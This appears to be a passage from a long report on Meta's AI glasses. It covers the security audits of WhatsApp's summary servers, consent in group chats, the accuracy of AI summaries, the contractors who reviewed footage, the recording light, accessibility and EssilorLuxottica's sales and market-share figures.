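| The server loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint | An insider could add code that copied every message | Strict checks on those settings | Trail of Bits |
| The fingerprint left out tables describing the server's hardware | A fake hardware device could read messages or keys from memory | Verification of the tables at startup | Trail of Bits |
| The phone trusted the server's own account of its security updates | Vulnerable firmware could pass as up to date | A check against AMD's signed certificate | Trail of Bits |
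| Attestations had no value unique to the connection | An attacker could reuse one stolen attestation on a fake server indefinitely | A random number from the phone | Trail of Bits |
| Meta supplied the encryption keys for the relay stage | Meta could give particular users special keys and identify them | Distribution of the keys through Fastly | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
| Approval for old software did not expire | An attacker could keep using a version with known flaws | Expiry dates | Bakos Lang and colleagues |

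Because the attestation did not include a random number, an attacker who broke into a single sealed machine once could have saved its credentials and set up a fake server anywhere. WhatsApp would have accepted that server as genuine and sent it people's messages.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues the firm found and partly resolved four. Meta left the other eight unresolved and explained why; all were of low or informational severity. NCC Group counted 16 of its 21 findings as fixed. Meta accepted the risk of four others and had not yet fixed the last, which was of low severity.

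These results are fairly reassuring about Meta's willingness to fix problems. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in the implementation, not in the idea of sealed hardware. But a sensible design did not prevent eight serious mistakes, and NCC Group warned that the code it reviewed might differ from the code Meta launched. Meta has changed the system since then, so a 2025 audit can't establish that every part of the 2026 version is secure.

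Users still have to trust several companies. Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that security depends on Meta not hiding harmful behaviour in code that outsiders cannot inspect, protecting its signing keys and not colluding with Fastly or Cloudflare. It also depends on AMD and Nvidia hardware, which they described as fairly new, with an imperfect track record. Meta lets eligible researchers examine the server software, but it keeps the AI models and their instructions private.

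Physical access is probably the hardest problem. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from supposedly protected machines. An outsider would have trouble getting into a Meta data centre, but some Meta employees work there. Meta uses encrypted memory, physical security and a list of approved machines to reduce the risk, and the anonymous routing makes it harder to find a particular person's messages.

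None of this auditing covers summaries on the glasses. A local model would avoid most of these risks because the messages would never travel to a data centre, but owners would still have to trust Meta's closed-source apps to behave as promised. The server design is riskier than the simpler on-device one, but the public evidence for it is much better.

### Consent in a group chat

One member of a WhatsApp group can summarise what everyone else wrote. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) explains that nobody else in the chat can see this. WhatsApp presents that as a privacy benefit for the person reading, but it also means that the people who wrote the messages get no chance to object.

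Meta has a reasonable case, because the reader already has the messages and could read them, search them or describe them to a friend. If nobody else gets access, a summary is arguably just another way to read, like a screen reader or a larger font. Requiring permission from every member would let one person in a group of 50 block a tool that someone else may badly need. Hughes, for example, wanted the feature because he cannot easily pick up his phone.

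The case against WhatsApp summaries is that permission to read a message does not include permission to run it through a company's AI. Someone who writes to a group about an illness or a divorce may have chosen to trust only the people in it. They have no easy way to check how Meta's software handles the text, or to correct a summary that changes their meaning. Many people will also not distinguish between a local model, a sealed server and an ordinary server, and may write less openly.

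In *How to Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) took a middle position, recommending that messaging services process encrypted content on the user's own device wherever possible and leave AI features off until the user agrees to them. The glasses feature would satisfy the first recommendation if Meta's claim of on-device processing is true. Joining the Early Access Program is a form of opting in, but only for the person wearing the glasses.

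Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting WhatsApp introduced for individual chats in April 2025, gives groups some control. It stops members from exporting the chat, prevents their phones from automatically saving its photos and videos, and blocks the use of its messages in AI features. WhatsApp says users can use the setting to choose which chats to share for AI features, including Message Summaries in the phone app.

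Meta has not said whether the setting covers the glasses. The broad promise to keep messages out of AI features suggests it should. But a summary made entirely on the phone does not involve "sharing" the chat with anyone, so Meta could argue that the setting does not apply. The glasses already respect a chat's settings in Messenger, where they will not read chats aloud in vanish mode, which makes messages disappear.

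Ideally, the glasses would skip any chat with Advanced Chat Privacy turned on and notify the wearer. If a chat were left out of "catch me up on my messages" without notice, the wearer could think nothing had happened in it. Until Meta clarifies whether the setting prevents summaries on the glasses, groups should not rely on it to do so. The setting also can't stop a member from taking a screenshot or copying messages into another chatbot.

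### How often AI gets conversations wrong

The audits tested whether strangers could access the messages but did not assess the accuracy of the summaries. The best recent figures on accuracy come from medicine. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that a language model had written from consultations (*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*).

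About 1.5% of the sentences contained something the conversation did not support. Of these errors, 43% were invented details and 30% were mistakes with negation, such as recording a symptom the patient had denied. The clinicians judged 44% of the errors serious enough to affect a patient's care if nobody corrected them. The model also left out relevant information from about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts.

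At an error rate of 1.5% per sentence, a three-sentence summary has about a 4% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent. Someone who asks for three such summaries a day would have about a 60% chance of hearing an error in any given week. Most errors would probably be harmless in a chat about weekend plans.

Group chats are probably harder to summarize than medical consultations. A consultation usually has two speakers with clear roles, while a group chat may have ten people joking, replying to old messages and holding two conversations at once. The medical study did not count naming the wrong speaker as a separate type of error. Newer models are probably more accurate than the ones it tested, but a model small enough to run on a phone may lose some of that gain.

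*Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 35% of summaries of ordinary conversations by the models of that time did not match the dialogue. The errors included confusing who had done what and leaving out a "not". Today's models are much better, so the 35% is out of date, but these types of error are still worth testing for.

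More capable models can also make subtler mistakes. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, found that large language models often added plausible conclusions that nobody had stated. For example, if three friends discuss restaurants near a station, a model might report that they agreed to meet at the station. The wearer hears this as a fact, though it is only a guess that may be a good one.

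Apple's notification summaries show how this technology can fail after a wide release. Apple launched them in late 2024, using a small model that runs on the phone. One user posted a summary suggesting that his mother had attempted suicide, when she had texted that a hike had almost killed her. In December, a summary of BBC notifications falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the head of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself.

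After the BBC complained, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It kept them for other apps, including messages, and italicized the text to distinguish it from the original notifications, which glasses without a screen cannot do. Apple's experience shows that running a model on the phone protects privacy but does not make the model accurate. It can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people share the strangest examples and ignore the correct ones.

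### One wrong name in a dinner plan

Suppose four friends are planning a birthday dinner for Jamie and have agreed to let Jamie choose the place. Priya suggests a Thai restaurant at seven. Jamie thanks her but prefers the pizzeria at eight. Sam replies "not Thai then, fine by me", and the chat moves on to presents.

The fourth friend, who has offered to book the table, is walking home and asks the glasses what Jamie suggested for dinner. The answer is "Jamie suggested the Thai restaurant at seven." That suggestion is in the chat, but someone else made it. The friend books the Thai restaurant, and the other three turn up at the pizzeria an hour later.

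The wearer has little reason to doubt the answer, because it is fluent and specific and fits the conversation. Someone reading the same mistake in the phone app would see the original messages below the summary and might notice Jamie's name beside the word "pizzeria". A listener hears the sentence once, perhaps over traffic noise, and cannot look back at it. Asking again may produce the same mistake, and the surest way to check is to take out the phone, which the feature is meant to make unnecessary.

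A small design change could prevent many of these errors. When the wearer asks about one person's message, the glasses could find it and read it aloud in full, with the sender's name and the time. The phone already stores the correct name with each message, so the model would not need to work out who wrote it. The model could still choose the wrong message, but the wearer would hear Priya's name and notice the mistake. Reading a 15-word message aloud takes about six seconds.

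## Investigations and surveys on cameras worn in public

Wearers keep prescription glasses on in toilets, courtrooms and doctors' surgeries, so they take the built-in camera into these places, whereas they can put a phone away after checking a message.

Meta promises that photos people take for themselves remain private, and its terms largely support that, but pictures that go to Meta AI don't have the same protection. In early 2026, workers in Kenya told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen people undressing and having sex in footage from the glasses. On most models, the light that warns bystanders about the camera is off when Meta AI takes a picture to answer a question.

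### When the wearer cannot take them off

Without glasses, someone with a -4.00 prescription sees clearly only up to 25 cm away, and someone at -6.00 only up to 17 cm. A gym can reasonably ask a customer to put away camera sunglasses, but someone at -6.00 who hands over their only glasses may not recognise a face across a desk.

Courts have some of the clearest rules. In the US, Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally bars photography in federal courtrooms during proceedings. England has banned photography in court since 1925, and a 1981 law forbids using a sound recorder there without the court's permission. None of these rules makes an exception for prescription lenses. An exception is hardly necessary because the rules forbid recording, and a witness who only looks through the glasses isn't recording, although nobody else in the courtroom can be sure of that.

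In early 2026, members of Mark Zuckerberg's team wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses into a Los Angeles courtroom. The judge scolded them and warned that they would have to destroy any recordings, according to Ticong in *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. In an exam hall, the glasses' speakers matter as much as the camera because they could quietly play recorded notes to a candidate.

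Sunglass Hut, one of Meta's retail partners, has a 2026 guide for shop staff called *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*. If a customer asks whether schools, gyms or hospitals ban the glasses, staff are to reply that users must follow the law and avoid capturing sensitive data. This leaves wearers to find out the rules for themselves. The guide has no advice for customers who need their glasses to see.

Owners can keep wearing the glasses with the power off, but a receptionist cannot easily tell whether a pair is off, so a venue that wants no cameras has to trust the wearer or ban the glasses. Owners can carry an ordinary pair to change into, although a second set of strong or progressive lenses can be expensive. A spare pair would not help Hughes, the disabled reviewer who cannot change his glasses by himself, so a fair rule would have to let people like him wear the glasses switched off.

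### What Meta keeps

What happens to a picture depends mainly on why the wearer took it. The table combines Meta's terms with Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (August 2026), a guide based partly on answers from Meta.

| Data | Where it goes | Review by people | AI training | Owner's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or video for the gallery | Stays on the glasses and phone | No | No | Choose whether to share it |
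| The same, with cloud media on | Meta's servers for 30 days | None described | No | Turn cloud media off |
| Picture taken to answer a question | Meta's servers, but not the owner's gallery | Contractors may label it | Yes | Avoid questions that use the camera |
| Voice request | Meta's servers for up to a year | Yes, with the pitch changed | Yes | Delete it in the app; EU owners can refuse storage |
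| Recording after a false "Hey Meta" | Meta's servers, until 90 days after detection at most | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Delete it sooner in the app |

Cloud media is optional, but owners need it for some functions, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice. Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses* explains how to turn it off under "Glasses privacy" in the app's device settings. Meta told Engadget that it does not use people's photos and videos for advertising or AI training, whether or not cloud media is on. The advice for shop staff is vaguer, and lists cloud services among the products whose own policies apply to photos shared with them.

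Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) applies the 90-day limit on recordings from false activations only once the company's systems detect the mistake. If they never do, Meta treats the recording as an ordinary request and can keep it for a year. Recordings also include background sound, so they may contain the voice of someone who never spoke to Meta AI. The notice covers only voice data, so it does not specify what happens to a photo that the glasses took by mistake at the same moment.

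PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025) describes how Meta made storing owners' voice recordings the default that spring and removed the opt-out. European owners can still refuse, according to Engadget. This is probably why The Decoder, a German publication, described storing recordings for product improvement as a matter of consent. The assistant still works for Europeans who refuse, so Meta could evidently offer Americans the same choice.

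Since 27 May 2026, Meta has used Europeans' conversations with Meta AI to improve its AI, according to Sunglass Hut, so Europeans do not have stronger protection on every point.

A setting called "Additional Data" could give owners a false sense of security. It controls whether Meta receives optional information about how they use the glasses. It has never covered photos and videos, so turning it off does not stop contractors from seeing a picture sent to Meta AI.

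Meta also uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements. Roytburg (2025) reported that this would begin on 16 December 2025 and include conversations through Meta Ray-Ban Display. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Meta promised exceptions for subjects including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

### Food logs as personal data

The health exception is hard to apply to food. A question about managing diabetes is clearly about health, but a record of eating frozen pizza four nights a week could be about health or shopping, and an advertiser would find it useful either way.

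A food log can also reveal things the wearer never typed in. Regular fasting during Ramadan suggests that the wearer is Muslim. Suddenly giving up alcohol and raw fish may suggest pregnancy, and long gaps followed by very large meals may suggest an eating disorder. A photo also shows the room, the people present and sometimes the name of the restaurant.

Meta does not appear to have published separate terms for the food log, so its general terms are the best guide. The App Store privacy label for *Meta AI* lists health and fitness among the data that the app may collect and link to a person's identity. Meta's disclosure for the app lists advertising among its uses of product data. A meal photo sent to Meta AI would presumably fall under the same rules as other camera questions, so a contractor might see it.

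Gizmodo asked in March whether people would want to give Meta all their food data. They could decide more easily if, before releasing the log, Meta disclosed how long it keeps entries, whether people review the photos, whether entries influence advertisements, and whether deleting an entry also removes it from training data. These details would matter more with the automatic logging Meta wants to add later, because the wearer would no longer choose each picture.

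### What the reviewers in Kenya saw

Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published their investigation on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses* reports that the journalists, who included the Kenyan freelancer Naipanoi Lepapa, spoke to more than 30 employees of Sama. Meta had hired Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, to label footage from the glasses.

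To label footage, workers repeatedly open an image or a clip, draw a box around each object and name it. Meta's models learn from thousands of these examples to recognise plants, vehicles or, presumably, food. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* says that the annotators also label speech.

Workers said the footage showed people using the toilet, undressing and having sex, as well as bank details. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one said, quoted by Fortune (2026). PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) quotes another, who believed that the people filmed did not know, because otherwise they would not have been recording. Sama banned personal devices in the office to prevent leaks, according to Business Standard (2026).

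Accidental pictures, taken when the glasses wrongly detect "Hey Meta", could explain part of this. UploadVR points out that Live AI, which holds a continuous conversation about what the camera sees, can also send video clips. A wearer might also leave a Live AI session running, or take the glasses off and put them on a bedside table.

Such accidents can be rare for each owner and still reach reviewers regularly, so an owner's experience is a poor guide to what reviewers see. As an invented example, if a million owners each triggered the camera by mistake once a month, and one in 10,000 of those pictures showed somebody undressed, there would be 100 such pictures a month.

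More than 30 interviews at one company are good evidence that intimate footage reached reviewers. They cannot establish how often it did, because the reporters had no random sample of the footage and workers remember shocking clips better than ordinary ones. Meta could show how often this happens by publishing the share of reviewed pictures that contain nudity or financial details, but it has not done so in its public replies.

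Accounts differ on whether owners had agreed to let contractors see their images. Fortune referred to users who opt into sharing data for AI training. The Decoder found that the assistant has to process speech, images and sometimes video to work, and that users cannot turn this processing off. The Decoder's account fits better with Engadget's August guide, which says that asking the assistant a question using the camera is enough to make the picture available to contractors. Owners may have accepted the terms without realizing that a worker in Nairobi could see inside their homes.

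Meta told Engadget that it sometimes has contractors review what people share with Meta AI to improve the product, as many other companies do, and that it filters the data to protect privacy. The review is reasonable, since somebody has to check whether the assistant identified a food correctly. Some workers described recognisable faces, so if they are right, the filtering did not always work.

Meta's wording is also softer than it used to be. Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues* quotes an earlier Meta FAQ, according to which the company stored all photos processed with AI and used them for training with the help of reviewers. The "sometimes" in the current wording may refer to how many pictures a person looks at, while the earlier FAQ described how many Meta kept.

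### The end of Sama, the lawsuits and the regulators

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to a BBC report summarised in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). On 16 April, Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. The timing looks bad for Meta but does not prove that it was punishing people for talking, because discovering poor handling of private footage would also be a reason to end the contract.

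Meta was still confirming that it used human review months after the change of contractor. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) drew on a Guardian investigation from August that again described contractors reviewing images sent to Meta AI.

*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama told its creditors in November that it was liquidating and blamed lawsuits. Former moderators had been suing Sama since 2022 over its earlier work for Facebook, so its legal troubles did not begin with the glasses. The liquidation may make it harder for courts and regulators to get records of what the reviewers saw.

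The main American case began in March in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs say Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to outside contractors. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that on 31 August the plaintiffs extended the case to bystanders who had never bought or worn the glasses. Meta said it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them.

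The bystanders never accepted Meta's terms, so they have an argument that owners lack. Their lawyers say that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let workers overseas inspect the recording. Meta may reply that people have limited rights over pictures taken of them in public, but that reply would be weaker for someone recorded in a private place, such as a guest in somebody's bathroom.

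MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (21 September 2026) covers later lawsuits by more owners, who allege that the glasses captured intimate or sensitive footage of them and exposed it to reviewers abroad. A court would still have to decide whether Meta misled anyone.

Regulators in the UK and Kenya also opened investigations, according to The Next Web, but neither appears to have published a finding. Kenya has an interest because the workers were there, and British owners may want to know whether Meta told them clearly enough that pictures could be sent there.

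### What the recording light means

Every pair of Meta's camera glasses has a white light on the front that blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking during a video. The light doesn't signal every use of the camera, though many people probably assume it does.

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the light on the company's glasses comes on for photos and videos that the wearer saves or streams, but not when Meta AI uses the camera to answer a question. Only the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, lights up in both cases, because of its hardware design.

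The light on the glasses comes on when the wearer takes a gallery photo, which Meta says it never sees. It stays off when the wearer asks a question, even though the picture taken to answer it goes to Meta's servers and perhaps to a contractor. A bystander who sees no light therefore cannot conclude that the camera is idle or that no company is receiving an image.

Meta argues that people stop noticing a signal they see all the time. If the light blinked at every question about a menu, bystanders might ignore it when somebody was filming them. Meta also argues that people mainly care whether the wearer can keep and share their picture, and it promises to remove key identifying information from pictures taken for AI. Both arguments are weaker now that the reviewers in Kenya have described recognisable faces. A second colour or a different blinking pattern for AI questions would partly answer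 the objection, though bystanders would have to learn what it meant.

It is unclear whether the light stays on during Live AI. Sunglass Hut tells its staff that it stays on for the whole session, but Meta's 2025 paper makes no exception for Live AI. Meta may treat Live AI differently because it is continuous, or may have changed its policy since 2025. Meta's current page, *Privacy, built in every pair*, refers only to content captured for the gallery.

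European privacy regulators criticised the recording light early on as too small, according to Carleton University. Meta enlarged it from 0.9 mm to 2 mm on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, making its area nearly five times as large if both figures are diameters. At three metres, a 2 mm light is still little more than a bright dot, so brightness, blinking and where the other person is looking matter more than its size.

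Some owners have blocked or disabled the glasses' privacy LED to film people secretly. The glasses already blocked picture-taking when they detected that the LED was covered. In July, Meta announced an update that also disables the camera after physical tampering. A month later, it promised another update to close what Schoon (2026), in *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses will kill another privacy LED loophole*, called the most obvious remaining loophole. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services from its platforms and takes legal action against sellers.

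These updates are worthwhile and make casual misuse harder. But Meta needed a second one within weeks, which suggests that bystanders should not fully rely on the light. Engadget concluded in August that Meta had not yet fully stopped people from getting around it. The new Gen 3 glasses kept the same privacy controls, according to Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses*.

### Experiments and surveys on bystanders

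Meta says it tested the light extensively to make it visible in daylight, but it gives no results in its July answers or on its privacy page. The most useful number would be the share of bystanders busy with something else who notice a photo being taken from one, three and five metres away.

*Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015), an experiment with laptops, gives some reason to doubt that bystanders will notice the glasses' recording light. It tested whether people noticed the small light that shows a webcam is recording. Fewer than half did while working on the computer, and only 5% did while sitting in front of it doing something else. A blinking light on a face may attract more attention than a steady one above a screen, since people look at faces. But the people in the experiment were in front of the light for some time, and a stranger on a train may see only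 one brief blink.

*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports interviews with 31 people, held over 12 sessions in cafés, about a device worn near them. Most were indifferent or negative. Whether they accepted recording depended partly on what they were doing at the time, and some wanted the wearer to ask first. With 31 participants, the study is more useful for identifying people's reasons than for measuring how common each view is.

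O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2023) surveyed 102 people online about what future augmented-reality headsets might do around them (*Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*). How much people wanted to know, and whether they wanted a say, varied with the activity and with their relationship to the wearer. A friend across the table and a stranger in a changing room would want different information, but the glasses' blinking white light gives both the same signal, which doesn't show whether the wearer is filming for a family album or a livestream.

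None of these studies used Meta's current glasses, and the café interviews took place when almost nobody wore a camera on their face. Familiarity could since have made people more relaxed, or warier after a year of news about secret filming, during which the nickname "perv glasses" caught on.

### Face recognition

Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses do not have face recognition, and Sunglass Hut tells its staff to explain this. The 2026 reports are about a possible future feature.

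The New York Times reported in February that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, perhaps within the year. On 8 June, *Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses could soon recognise who you're looking at* (Cross, 2026) raised the same prospect and said the wearer could hear the person's name. Two weeks later, Meta said it had explored tools for identifying people the wearer knows but had not put the feature into active development, according to MacRumors' *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026). It said it was still working through the privacy and social concerns.

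Meta's statement does not rule out internal tests, because exploring a tool can include building and trying a prototype. But given that statement, the earlier headlines are not a good reason for owners to expect the feature soon.

In 2024, two Harvard students showed that the camera on Ray-Ban Meta glasses is good enough for face recognition. They streamed video from the glasses to a computer, ran the faces through a public face-search service and used the results to find strangers' names and other details. The recognition happened outside the glasses, and anyone could do something similar with a phone. Building face recognition into the glasses would make it available to people with no technical skill.

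Face recognition limited to people the wearer knows would be much less dangerous than a version that identifies strangers, and it could help people with poor sight or difficulty recognising faces. But the glasses would still have to scan every face in view to find the ones the wearer knows, and strangers would have no chance to refuse.

### Blind and low-vision wearers

For somebody who cannot read a label, a camera on the face works better than a phone because it points where the head points and leaves both hands free for a cane, a guide dog or a shopping basket. The glasses work with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Sunglass Hut says the app has more than 900,000 blind and low-vision members and 9 million volunteers. These figures cover all the app's users, most of whom may never have worn the glasses.

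Research on similar phone software suggests that AI descriptions can help blind and low-vision people, but it also found many mistakes. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications for Blind and Low Vision People*, Gonzalez Penuela, Collins and colleagues (2024) had 16 blind and low-vision people use an AI description app for two weeks. Participants used it to check details of familiar objects and to avoid touching dangerous ones. They rated satisfaction at only 2.76 out of 5 and trust at 2.43 out of 4. AI models have improved much since then, so Muse Spark would probably score higher. The study did not test glasses.

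Blind wearers also face a greater privacy risk. They may need Meta AI to read a bank letter, a prescription or a medical test result, and each question sends a picture to Meta. Engadget advises people to avoid using the AI features with documents that contain personal details. That is sensible for sighted owners, who can read the letter themselves, but blind wearers would lose one of the glasses' most valuable uses. An option to exclude such pictures from human review would help them most.

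In *The AT Effect*, Profita, Albaghli and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,200 people about someone wearing a head-mounted display in public. Respondents found it more acceptable when they learned that the device helped a person with a disability. A venue could make a similar allowance by permitting the glasses as an aid while forbidding recording. Staff would need to handle this discreetly, since wearers should not have to explain their eyesight in front of strangers.

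### Phone cameras and glasses without a camera

Meta's best argument about bystanders is the comparison with phones. Almost everyone carries a phone camera, which has no front light to show when it is filming. Meta points out that its glasses have had such a light from the start. Someone determined to film in secret can also buy a hidden camera with no light.

A person filming with a phone usually has to hold it up and aim it, so other people can tell roughly what is happening. Someone wearing glasses only has to look. People in the café interviews said this subtlety and the ease of recording made the glasses different from other cameras. A phone also spends most of the day in a pocket with its camera covered, whereas prescription glasses face outward for as long as the wearer is awake. The recording light makes up for some of this when it works and someone notices it.

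Meta now sells glasses without a camera, Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which it announced in September 2026. They have speakers and microphones. Henderson (2026), in *Meta responds to smart glasses concerns by ditching the camera*, presented them as an option for people worried about the cameras. Someone who mainly wants calls, podcasts and spoken answers would give up little, and people in a changing room would not have to wonder whether the glasses were filming them.

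Without a camera, a wearer of the audio pair could not take photos or ask about what is in view, which rules it out for many blind users. A food log would have to rely on spoken entries. The glasses would still have microphones, so Meta's terms on voice recordings would still matter, and an English court would still object if someone used the glasses to record. Security staff would have to check that a pair of Ray-Bans has no camera before letting it through, because from a few steps away it may look much like one that does.

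## Sales figures and the wider product line

People with poor eyesight wear their glasses every day, whether or not they plan to use an AI assistant. This makes them attractive customers for Meta, which wants people to use its assistant often. They are also attractive to EssilorLuxottica, which can sell them lenses as well as a frame.

EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. Sales roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, then growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. The company's headline results do not separate prescription pairs from the rest, so they do not show whether the Optics Styles attracted the customers they were designed for.

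### The case for selling to prescription wearers

On Meta's January 2026 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that billions of people wear glasses or contact lenses to correct their sight. He compared the moment to the arrival of smartphones and said it was hard to imagine that most glasses would not be AI glasses within several years.

The comparison is partly sound, because people who already wear glasses don't have to get used to having something on their face. But smartphones could do far more than the phones they replaced, while someone considering AI glasses usually already has a smartphone. Ordinary glasses also cost less, never need charging and can be worn in a courtroom without any problem.

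Longer wear should give people more chances to use Meta AI. Someone who wears sunglasses for two hours a day could wear a prescription pair for 16. The battery lasts eight hours, so the assistant would be available for only about four times as long as it is on the sunglasses, unless the wearer stops to charge the glasses. People may not ask more questions in those extra hours, since they will spend many of them at a desk beside a computer.

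EssilorLuxottica has a simpler reason to want these customers. It earns money from selling them frames and lenses, even if they never speak to Meta AI. The company owns Ray-Ban, makes lenses (including the Transitions lenses that several reviewers chose) and runs optical chains such as LensCrafters. Hughes bought his Blayzer from David Clulow, another of its chains, and the frame accounted for less than half of what he paid.

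Smart glasses also seem to have helped the rest of EssilorLuxottica's business. Eyewear Intelligence's *EssilorLuxottica posts record growth in Q3*, on the third quarter of 2025, credits the smart glasses boom with increasing the use of premium lenses and improving the Ray-Ban brand's standing.

The partnership with EssilorLuxottica gives Meta access to opticians. EssilorLuxottica (2026) put its network at nearly 20,000 shops in April, after a deal with a Thai chain added about 2,000. The market research firm IDC considers a place beside the prescription lenses in opticians' shops extremely hard for rivals to copy (*Smart Glasses Surge*, 2026). Meta has also bought a 3% stake in EssilorLuxottica for €3 billion, according to UploadVR's *Meta smart glasses drive EssilorLuxottica's growth*.

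### Sales from 2025 to autumn 2026

In February 2025, EssilorLuxottica said it had sold 2 million Ray-Ban Meta glasses since their launch in late 2023. A year later, EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported selling more than 7 million AI glasses across all its brands in 2025 alone. The table shows what followed. Its growth figures for the whole group exclude changes in exchange rates.

| Period | Group revenue growth | AI glasses |
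|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11.2% | More than 7 million pairs sold |
| First quarter of 2026 | 10.8% | New optical models "off to a strong start" |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8.7% | Sales nearly doubled |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 7.2% | Revenue up 20%, including Nuance Audio |

Investors can learn very little from the "strong start" in EssilorLuxottica's first-quarter results. The quarter ended on 31 March, the day the companies announced the Optics Styles and opened preorders. The launch can therefore have contributed almost nothing to that quarter's revenue, although EssilorLuxottica's executives said it had fuelled strong results in wearables. The company published the results on 22 April, eight days after the frames were due to reach opticians.

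The second quarter was the first full quarter for the new frames. Neerman (2026) reported in *EssilorLuxottica doubles sales of AI glasses* that sales of AI glasses nearly doubled, and SGB Media noted continued demand online and in shops. EssilorLuxottica had said that the glasses and American tariffs reduced its 2025 profit margin, but Eyewear Intelligence's *EssilorLuxottica reverses margin slide in H1* reported that the glasses' growing share of sales was starting to help profits.

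In October, EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported that third-quarter wearables revenue rose 20%. That is far below the near-doubling of the previous quarter. The figure combines AI glasses with Nuance Audio, the company's glasses for people with hearing loss, so growth in AI glasses alone could be somewhat higher or lower. *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, also describes a slowdown in sales of the Ray-Ban glasses made with Meta.

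One possible reason is that Meta started selling cheaper glasses in June. If the average pair brought in 20% less, revenue would rise by only 20% even with 50% more pairs sold. Some buyers may also have waited for the Gen 3 glasses, which arrived a week before the quarter ended. The comparison was also harder because wearables had already added more than 4 percentage points to the group's growth in the third quarter of 2025. Privacy worries may have put some people off too. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

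EssilorLuxottica's third-quarter results allow a rough estimate of the size of its wearables business. Its traditional business grew by more than 6%, wearables by 20% and the whole group by 7.2%. If those two parts make up the whole company, wearables accounted for at most about 9% of revenue in the same quarter a year earlier, or €590 million. Most of the company's revenue still comes from ordinary lenses and frames.

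EssilorLuxottica's summaries of its results for 2025 and for the first and third quarters of 2026 give neither the number of Optics Styles sold nor the share of AI glasses sold with prescription lenses. Executives sometimes disclose more on calls with investors, so the figures may exist elsewhere. Without them, readers cannot check the central commercial claim, because total sales could double through sunglasses, new countries or discounts while the number of prescription buyers stayed the same.

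Even if the prescription share rose after March, say from 30% to 40%, the increase could come partly from people who would otherwise have bought a $379 pair and added lenses. The useful number is how many buyers would not have bought AI glasses without the new frames. A survey of Optics buyers could give a reasonable estimate, especially if it asked which other pairs they had tried on.

### What the market shares count

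Estimates of Meta's market share in 2025 and 2026 range from 46% to 94%, mostly because research firms differ in what they include.

IDC's best-known figure for Meta's market share is 72.2% for 2025, from *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026). It covers both smart glasses and virtual reality headsets, including Meta's Quest. The equivalent figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 75.7% (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025). A figure of 76.1% is also attributed to IDC, but it does not match IDC's published shares for that quarter, for the full year or for early 2026. It may refer to another period or a narrower group of products, and it is best not to use it until its source is found.

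A second IDC series covers only devices with displays, so it leaves out the Optics Styles and most of Meta's other glasses. In that series, IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* gives Meta a 45.7% share for the second quarter of 2026.

Two other firms, Omdia and Counterpoint Research, count AI glasses separately from headsets. Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026) and Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) report Omdia's estimates. Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimates. Counterpoint's 94% figure covers only glasses without a display.

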